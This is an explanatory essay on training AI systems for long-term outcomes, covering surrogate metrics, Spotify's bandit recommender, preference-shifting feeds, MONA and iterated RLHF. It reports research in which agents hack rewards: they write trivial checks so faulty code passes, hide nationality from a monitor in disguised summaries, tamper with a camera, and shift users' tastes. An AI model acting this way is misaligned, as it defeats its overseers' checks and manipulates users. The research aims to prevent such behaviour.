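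A surrogate that misses 35% of the good variants might still be worth using. The researchers point out that two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 1.5 times as many to find the same number of winners. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the company has enough good ideas to test. The 63-day average is also fairly easy to predict from the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it, whereas predicting whether someone will subscribe next year is harder.

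The specialists Sigerson and colleagues brought together largely agreed that the short-run version of the target metric is hard to beat as a surrogate. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the right decision, an easier standard than getting the size of an effect right. They also gave exceptions. Monthly active users, for instance, has no obvious one-week version, and people book travel too rarely for a short test to measure bookings well. Short-run revenue can mislead when a change raises revenue at the expense of engagement, and a new product has little relevant history.

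Because of problems like the free-time effect, the specialists expected bias in observational surrogates, which companies fit to ordinary usage data instead of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which a range of observational methods often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the sign wrong. Yet two organisations reported that their observational surrogates mostly led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results. Both findings can be true because a biased estimate can still lead to the same decision. In the free-time example, the index showed a gain of two points when the real gain was one, but either gain supports a launch.

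Observational surrogates can also make a result look too certain. If the early measures explain only 10% of the variation in the long-term outcome, the predictions vary much less than the outcomes do, and a confidence interval based on them is about a third as wide as one based on the outcomes themselves ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). The narrower interval doesn't account for the possibility that the surrogacy assumption is false.

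Learning a surrogate from past experiments avoids much of the confounding, and the specialists preferred it where possible. But each long experiment gives only one data point, consisting of its short-run and long-run effects, and few companies have run at least as many experiments as there are measures in the index, which is the minimum needed. Teams also tend to stop clearly harmful experiments early, so there is less evidence about how well a surrogate detects harm.

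Chance differences between groups can also make early signs look more predictive than they are. Suppose a company randomly divides its users into two groups and changes nothing. If one group happens to contain keener users, it will be more active after a week and also after two months. Across many such fake experiments, the measured short-run and long-run effects will be strongly related even though every true effect is zero. One remedy is to split the users in each real experiment into two halves and measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other, so that the same chance difference can't influence both.

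A surrogate that worked for past changes can fail once a team starts optimizing for it. In one participant's example, a company finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then starts sending notifications every 7 days. Engagement at 7 days goes up, but the link no longer holds. This is Goodhart's law again, and a team can't detect it from past data. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate. Their findings are a consensus among specialists, many of them from the platforms concerned. The specialists also thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on this.

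### Spotify's impatient bandits

A surrogate index helps a company choose between versions of a service, but a recommender has to choose among individual shows every day, including new ones, and it gets feedback only on the shows it recommends. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. *Impatient Bandits*, by Zhang and colleagues, presents a method for cases where the outcome takes 60 days to arrive but becomes easier to predict along the way, which they call progressive feedback. For example, a listener who has played a new show on six of the first ten days will probably keep listening, and one who hasn't returned at all probably won't.

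For each listener $u$, Spotify records whether they played the show on each of the 60 days, and this record is $Y_u$. The reward is the number of days played. The model has two levels:

$$\theta_a \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y_u \mid \theta_a \sim N(\theta_a, V)$$

The list $\theta_a$ contains the average engagement with show $a$ on each of the 60 days. Its mean across shows is $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much shows differ and on which days their engagement tends to rise or fall together. $V$ describes how listeners to the same show differ. The researchers estimate all three from older shows with complete records. Daily plays are zeros and ones, so the normal distribution is an approximation, but it makes the calculations fast.

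A Bayesian filter then keeps an up-to-date estimate for each show. For a new comedy podcast, for example, it starts with the average for earlier comedy podcasts and a wide margin of uncertainty. As more of the listeners' records arrive each day, the filter revises its estimates for all 60 days, including days no listener has reached. If past shows with a strong day 5 usually had a strong day 50, a good day 5 raises the estimate for day 50. The expected reward is the sum of the 60 estimates.

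The system also needs to try shows that it has little data on. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a random value from the range of plausible rewards for each show and recommending the show with the highest draw. A new show has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and reaches some listeners. As evidence comes in, the range narrows, and a weak show gradually stops being recommended.

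An early sign is more useful when it correlates more strongly with the outcome. Suppose enough people have tried a show that its average on one early measure is known exactly. If that average has a correlation of $\rho$ with the final outcome across shows, knowing it removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the outcome. A correlation of 0.7 therefore removes 49% of the variance, which reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.51}$, or 71%, of its original value. If the standard deviation across new shows is 4 days of listening, it falls to about 2.9 days.

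| Correlation with the outcome | Variance removed | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% |

The gain is smaller with few listeners because the early average is uncertain. If the variance among listeners is 100 times the variance among shows, the first 100 listeners provide only half the reduction, or 24.5% at a correlation of 0.7. A larger audience makes the early signs more reliable, although the final outcome still takes 60 days to observe.

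The theory expresses this in terms of regret, which is the average reward lost by not always recommending the best show. Leaving out a small rounding term, the bound for day $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}_t] \le e^{-I_t}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{\sigma^2/v + N_t}}$$

$K$ is the number of shows, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward among listeners to the same show, and $v$ is the variance of average rewards among shows. $N_t$ counts the recommendations old enough to have complete results. $I_t$, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much the early signs add to what is already known about a show from the complete results. When the early signs add nothing, $I_t$ is zero and the bound is the usual one for delayed rewards. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, $e^{-I_t}$ is 0.71 before any complete results arrive, the same as the remaining standard deviation in the table.

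The bound holds from the second day, before any 60-day result is available, but it is very loose at that stage. With 200 shows and no early signs, it allows a loss of 46 standard deviations of show quality, while picking shows at random would lose a little under three. The factor $e^{-I_t}$ is more informative. In simulations with artificial data, the reduction in regret from early signs closely followed the theoretical value.

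The researchers then ran simulations with real listening records from 200 podcasts. One version of the algorithm waited for complete rewards, and another used only whether listeners returned on the second day. Both did about equally badly until day 60. The waiting version then improved, while the second-day version kept falling behind because it optimized for the wrong measure. The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that received every outcome immediately. In a further simulation, one of 60 shows was replaced each day, so the waiting version's information was always out of date. The impatient bandit had less than half the cumulative regret of either alternative.

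These gains depended on patterns learned from older shows. When the researchers replaced those patterns with an uninformative starting point, the impatient bandit did about as badly as the version that waited. The method therefore needs new shows to develop roughly as old ones did.

### The test on Spotify's home page

Spotify tested the filter in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. It used a shelf on the home page with up to 20 podcasts that the user had not yet tried. Both groups saw shows ranked by the same formula, which Spotify had derived from a reinforcement learning model:

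$$\text{score} = P(\text{discovery} \mid \text{impression}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{60-day active days} \mid \text{discovery}]$$

An impression means the show appeared on the user's screen, and a discovery means the user played part of an episode. A show with a 10% chance of discovery and 3 expected active days scores 0.30. One with a 6% chance and 8 expected days scores 0.48 and ranks higher.

The two groups differed only in how the system estimated active days. For the control group, it used data from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default value. For the treatment group, it used the Bayesian filter, which could learn from recent listeners. The test partners did not prioritize deliberate exploration, so neither group had Thompson sampling, and the experiment tested only the prediction half of the method.

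| Change in treatment group | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | nearly +30% | slightly down |
| 60-day active days per impression | over +50% | +7% |
| 60-day minutes per impression | over +50% | over +10% |

The system recommended about as many recent shows as before but chose better ones. Data from six months later showed that impressions had moved from shows listeners soon dropped to shows they kept playing. Active days rose by 50% while discoveries rose by only 30%, so each discovery must have led to at least 15% more active days. Across all shows, however, the long-term gains came with slightly fewer discoveries, so a team judging the change by first plays might have rejected it.

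These are very large effects for an A/B test, but the control group's recommendations used no information about how well a recent show kept its listeners. The 50% gain is relative to that default, and the experiment did not include Spotify's older policy of ranking by discoveries alone. The figures also count only listening that began with the shelf. Some of it may have replaced listening to other podcasts, so the test doesn't show that people listened more overall. Spotify extended the method to other parts of the app after further tests and then introduced it for all users.

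The filter has an advantage over a surrogate index when the early signs mislead. If a podcast releases ten episodes in its first ten days and then stops, the filter will overrate it at first, but later listening data will bring the estimate down. A surrogate index isn't corrected this way unless someone keeps the experiment running.

### Asking users about the future

Early signs can also come from asking people directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the company wanted a more direct measure because models trained only on signals such as likes and watch time tend to favor videos with high short-term value and miss the interests that matter in the long term.

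*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day. A model that already used 28 days of each person's behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded activity, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Asking whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time, which is what most surveys of this kind ask, made no significant difference.

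Meta can't ask about every video, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the answers. The ranking system then raised videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 and lowered those below 0.38. The researchers chose the lower threshold so that about 60% of the negative predictions would be right, so a substantial share of the lowered videos were ones the user would have wanted more of.

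In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of objectionable content by 1.36%, while likes rose by 0.169%. Sessions per user, the study's measure of retention, rose by 0.030% (margin of error ±0.026). The gain in retention was therefore tiny, and the drop in complaints was the clearer result.

The survey collects foresight feedback, which Liang and colleagues distrust because the system being judged can influence the forecast. The risk is smaller here because people are predicting their own behavior and Meta can check within a day whether they were right. But the ranking model learns from predicted survey answers, not from actual returns, so it could still come to favor videos that make people intend to come back, even if they then forget to. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day experiment do not establish longer-term value to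 users.

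## The case for training on short horizons with human foresight

Hindsight simulation and surrogates both bring later outcomes into the reward. Advocates of short horizons want to keep those outcomes out because they think rewarding a capable system for distant outcomes is dangerous. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end reinforces every earlier action that helped to produce it, whether or not anyone understands how. This is a strength when the reward is exactly right. In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won a game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol after playing a 37th move that had looked like a blunder to top players. The rules of Go define winning, so a strange move that helps to win is a good move. The measure of success for an assistant or a feed is much rougher, so a strange action that raises the score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the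 measure.

One common flaw is that the score depends on people's reactions, and the system can change the people.

### How a longer horizon rewards changing the user

Suppose a feed can show calm posts or angry ones. A user opens calm posts half the time and angry posts 40% of the time, but each angry post shown raises the chance of opening the next one by five percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. A policy trained on the next click shows calm posts. Over ten posts, though, calm posts bring 5 clicks on average and angry posts bring 6.2, so a policy trained on the ten-post total shows angry ones, and its whole gain comes from making the user more likely to open them.

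Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call this kind of effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's users or data that the system's own behaviour causes. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it did not exist, and they warn that a new algorithm or training regime can reveal it. In the feed example, the incentive stays hidden while training counts only the next click, and extending the horizon to ten posts reveals it.

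Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated media recommendations using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' tastes. This shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn this strategy when users' tastes are easy to shift, but a simulation cannot show how easily real users' tastes shift.

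Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. In one set of results, the recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by users' preferences at the time of each recommendation, which it had helped to change, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty reduced the reward that a company would normally measure by about 30%, but the recommender then also did well by users' initial preferences.

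However, people's starting preferences aren't always the right standard. Most people would not call it harm if someone learned to love jazz through a music service. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), also by Carroll and colleagues, studies this problem with a theoretical model in which the system can influence the preferences that define its reward. The researchers compared eight natural definitions of what an aligned system should optimise and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

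These works are theory and simulation, and the earlier ones predate today's AI assistants. They make a good case that the incentive exists, but they don't measure its effect on any real service or show that short horizons are enough. If the user in the feed example happens to see three angry posts early, the chance of opening a fourth is 55%, so a policy trained on the next click also switches to angry posts and keeps pushing the user the same way. A short horizon removes the reward for starting such a change but still rewards exploiting one that has already begun. Preventing the drift therefore requires somebody to judge where each step leads.

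### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, combined a short horizon with that kind of judgement in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method is a defence against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer would not want.

The researchers separate reward hacks that need only one action, such as a flattering answer, from those that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. MONA addresses only multi-step hacks, which the researchers consider harder to detect. There are many more possible sequences than single actions, an early action can weaken the checks on a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no human evaluator has seen.

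In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy in situation $s_i$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v(s_{i+1})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $v(s_{i+1})$ is the expected return from the next situation onwards. MONA drops the second term and chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is the same as before. The approval $r^A$ is an evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator gives it without seeing what the agent later achieves, so the reward encourages only planning that makes sense to the evaluator. Developers can collect complete runs as usual, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply a standard training algorithm to the steps.

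Take an agent that first writes a set of checks for a program and then writes the program. An evaluator scores the checks, and the program's reward is the share of those checks that it passes. These invented numbers show how the two objectives can disagree:

| Choice at step 1 | Evaluator's score for the checks | Expected reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
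| Easy checks | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training maximises the total reward across both steps, so it favours easy checks, even though they make it hard to tell whether the program works. MONA trains step 1 only on the evaluator's score, so it favours thorough checks, and at step 2 it trains the agent to pass whatever checks it has written. The evaluator doesn't need to realise that easy checks are part of a trick, as long as it scores them slightly lower than thorough ones. If both kinds scored 0.9, MONA would favour neither, and which kind the agent wrote would depend on the model's habits.

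Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximise. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, while under MONA they run only through the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. Under the theorem, the agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the evaluator about the current step.

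### The experiments

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings, each with a known flaw in the reward. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

The first setting was the programming task, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and a separate copy scored the agent's checks for validity and correctness but not for coverage. Over ten runs, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on tests that the agent had not written. The agent had learned to write checks so easy that a wrong program could pass them.

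Two details of the design probably helped MONA. The score for the checks carried only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so a model under ordinary training lost very little reward by writing worse checks. Multiplying that weight by ten would not change which checks score best under MONA, but it might have narrowed the gap between the two methods. The model that scored the checks may also have been stricter than its instructions required. David Lindner, one of the lead researchers, told Filan (2025) that it probably favoured more comprehensive checks and that the team had not tested rewarding correctness alone. He considers that preference realistic because a human evaluator would also find a set of trivial checks odd.

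In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, the best possible average without nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded it with almost no penalties, because it had learned to pass on nationality in a disguised form. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

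This experiment is better evidence that rewarding the final decision can teach hidden signalling than that the monitor's penalty taught the agent to evade detection. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded open mentions of nationality, and the agent still disguised them. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training.

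The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could collect the reward more than once by interfering with the camera. The researchers could set the horizon to any number of steps. An agent with a horizon of one step and accurate approval did the task properly, while agents with long horizons learned to interfere. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without bringing back interference. The range of safe horizons was wider when interference took more steps. A developer would not normally know how many steps an unwanted strategy needs, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

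MONA could also remove bad behavior that an agent already had. One agent started with a policy that always interfered with the camera, and it unlearned this in about the time that a new agent took to learn the task. An experiment in which two agents bid against each other in auctions was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

Few follow-ups have been published. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent study that has not been peer reviewed, reuses the original grid environment. In the original team's released data, neural-network agents interfered with the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Agents trained with MONA never interfered and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the data but did not repeat the full training. He then replaced the ideal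 evaluator with simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best agent never interfered with the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that has barely learned to move boxes has little opportunity to cheat with them, so his result is almost no evidence yet on whether learned approval is safe.

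### What a short horizon might cost

Training that reinforces only steps an evaluator can appreciate will miss some excellent steps that nobody can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have made AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to learn.

The MONA paper gives two theorems in reply. If the approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of each action assuming that a human expert takes over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The second result holds because the agent can pick the best next step at every point, while the expert may not. Both theorems assume that the evaluator's estimates are accurate. Both also define success by the reward in use, so an evaluator who perfectly predicted a flawed reward would lead MONA to the same reward hacks as ordinary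 training.

The informal reply is that people can recognise good ideas that they could not have produced. Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to invent. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the 37th move was a weaker counterexample than it seems, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves discovered by Go programs are harder to appreciate, because they make sense only after about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would give a much better idea of how much performance is lost by relying on human judgement than the existing experiments, in which MONA produced better programs partly because the team had chosen tasks where the measured reward was misleading.

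Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed more ordinary tasks with readers of their blog post, also titled *MONA*. One reader worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn to please its judge without getting anything done. Shah replied that if the task was to book a table at a restaurant, an inattentive judge might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The agent would be a little inefficient but still useful. He also recommended showing the judge the immediate result of each click, which gives the judge one step of hindsight.

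In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still notice and fix. Their decision not to recommend it may now be out of date. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical multi-step tasks and reports substantially more reward hacking by the one trained with more reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that MONA would be the best remedy, or that developers would fail to notice the hacks.

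### When the evaluator's forecast is wrong

Standard RLHF is close to MONA with a human rater giving the approval, so Liang and colleagues' experiments with immediate feedback are evidence of how a short-horizon method performs when the evaluator knows only what the assistant has revealed.

Farquhar and colleagues would not dispute this. They class telling users what they want to hear as a single-step reward hack, which MONA cannot fix, and argue that single steps are easier to oversee. Evaluation also takes place during training, when nobody is waiting for an answer, so an expert with the specifications, another AI model or a research team that spends months on one question could do it instead of the customer.

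Richard Ngo raised a harder objection in a 2020 critique of myopic training, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an evaluator judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the evaluator imagines a bestseller but fails to notice that it would be propaganda, they will approve the first step of a plan they would reject on reflection. Training can then reward a multi-step hack through the evaluator's flawed prediction. Lindner conceded that such a policy could be optimal even under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it because the early steps of such plans usually look odd or pointless.

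Filan answered that the danger comes from evaluators with partial foresight, who can predict that a step will lead to a high score but not the bad means of getting it. Someone who can't predict the high score won't reward the step for that reason, and someone who sees the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight was rare in one person but agreed that a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, could produce it. Traders might notice that a loan summary contains hidden information and correctly bet on a high score without telling anyone why.

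This is also where Farquhar and colleagues disagree with hindsight simulation. They rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the cautious end, evaluators ask whether a step would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. The researchers usually prefer a slightly looser question, whether the step looks useful if the agent carries on. Approval based on simulated outcomes is further along the scale. At the far end, the evaluator waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

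Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated outcome in the loan setting. A frozen model, which training did not change, read each summary and made the loan decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model decided accordingly. In their reply to Liang and colleagues, they cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback.

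The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that keeping outcomes out of the approval protects against flaws in the outcome measure, provided that the evaluator's own judgement doesn't share them. The experiment's measure rewarded the use of nationality, so any accurate simulation would have passed that flaw on. In the simulated shop, which scored purchases by their benefit to the customer, hindsight corrected the false claims. But the shop had a similar failure when the measure was incomplete, as with the customer who never learned of the cheaper dishwasher.

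### Short-sighted training and far-sighted models

Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic model. Language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, because the human writing they learn from is planned. A model could pick up long-term goals in the same way, or from another part of its training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that such a model might reason about its situation and choose an action that commits its later steps to its own goal. MONA wouldn't reward this, but might not prevent it if each step looked good to the evaluator.

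An agent can also find a reward hack by accident. If the first step of a bad plan happens to earn high approval, myopic training will reinforce it, and the next step can then exploit the new situation. This is how the angry posts took over the feed with a next-click policy. Farquhar and colleagues judge such accidents much less dangerous than a search for long-term hacks, but they don't claim to have proved it. They also show that reward doesn't always change smoothly with the horizon. In a small constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a tempting path and ends with −91. Developers therefore can't assume that each extra step of horizon will slightly increase both performance and risk.

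### Where the two camps agree

Both camps want long-run consequences to count, and neither trusts a score that the system can inflate by influencing the person who gives it. To prevent that, Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's forecast, while Farquhar and colleagues keep the agent's results out of the approval. Lindner also made an argument to Filan that is very close to the one for hindsight simulation. A simulation separate from the agent could help an evaluator, because someone who watches a simulated future in which they take a mind-altering chemical and then approve of everything would be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it.

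The two methods can be combined, because one changes what the evaluator sees and the other changes how far back training passes the reward. A developer could show an expert the simulated result of a single answer and use the expert's score to reward only that answer. In a shop where one answer leads to one purchase, this would provide most of the benefit of hindsight without rewarding the assistant for setting up the purchase in earlier chats. The researchers would still disagree about tasks with dozens of steps, where the simulation has to include the agent's own later actions. Liang and colleagues expect better world models to make such forecasts more reliable, while Farquhar and colleagues would give up some performance to avoid rewarding a plan that works in the simulator for reasons nobody can explain.

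## The case for repeated correction

With hindsight simulation, surrogates and human foresight, the developer chooses a training signal in advance. Advocates of repeated correction doubt that any such signal will stay reliable, because developers can check a reward only against behaviour they have already seen, and training then produces new behaviour. Suppose the shopping assistant's developer lets raters see the product specifications. False claims about 8K will stop earning high scores, but the next version may earn them with confident promises about delivery dates, which the specifications don't cover. Advocates therefore think the developer should expect such errors, look for them in the current system's behaviour, and change the system each time one appears.

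### Labelling the situations a learner reaches

The clearest argument for repeated correction comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of returning to it. When the program drifts slightly, it reaches a position that the recordings barely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

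Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this problem. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ makes a mistake in the situations that the expert $\pi^*$ visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let $J$ be the total cost, where each step costs at most 1. Plain imitation then guarantees only that

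$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra term is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$, or one unit of cost per step. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a policy that is right 99% of the time on the expert's route but wrong at every step when it acts on its own.

The worst case overstates what usually happens, but Ross and colleagues cite an example with an exact answer. A system predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and makes a mistake 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to rely on its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

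$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

If a slip makes all later items wrong until another slip happens to cancel it, the system makes about 0.5 mistakes on average over 10 steps and about 29 over 100. A sequence ten times as long therefore has more than fifty times as many mistakes. If mistakes did not compound, the average over 100 steps would be one.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert performs the task and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions. In the next round, the policy performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process. For a self-driving car, the data then includes examples of returning to the lane from the places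 where the policy tends to leave it.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations visited over $N$ rounds, $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\epsilon_N$ is also 0.01 and a mistake adds cost only on the step where it happens, then $u = 1$ and the main term falls from 100 to 1. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover from a mistake, the main term is 5. But if the car can drive off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the main term returns to 100. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on whether an expert could recover from the mistakes.

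In tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The theory requires a lot of supervision, since the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. It also assumes an expert who knows the right action as soon as they see the situation. DAgger addresses errors that build up over many steps, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a label when a developer learns about a mistake only months later.

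### Why a fixed reward model wears out

Language models trained with RLHF have a similar problem. The reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an early policy wrote, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from such answers. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the early answers mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model is least reliable for the high-scoring answers that training is meant to produce.

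Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage done by optimising too hard against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They checked the results with the gold model.

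The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, a form of Goodhart's law. The researchers described it with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

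The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes the loss from exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see no sign of the peak or of the point where the gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

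More training data and larger reward models reduced overoptimization, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that methods which train directly on preferences follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

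These experiments used much older and smaller models than today's, but newer work points the same way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Optimising further than about $\log M$ brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

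The safe value of $K$ grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, the size of the largest dataset in the study, would raise the achievable gain by about 11%. However, the theory behind the formula treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of the others. In practice, answers that resemble a good one are often good too, so developers have a reason to collect new comparisons of answers similar to the best ones they have found so far.

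### Collecting new judgements each round

In iterated RLHF, the developer asks people to compare answers from the current policy, retrains the reward model on those comparisons, trains the policy against it, and repeats the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version and reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained this way to models trained on a fixed dataset. Companies have often run such rounds weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). However, RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so later rounds may give people fewer real alternatives to compare.

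Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether the rounds eliminate over-optimisation or only delay it. They ran four rounds, each with comparisons for 1,000 instructions, using a policy of 410 million parameters and again a larger model in place of human judges. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. In later rounds, when the policy started afresh each time, the true score stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

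Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. The safest way to train the policy was to restart from the original model each round, using the improved reward model. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had over-optimised in the second round did not recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Correcting the reward model was therefore not enough to correct a policy that had already learned from the old one, even though the simulated judge made no mistakes.

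### When retraining settles

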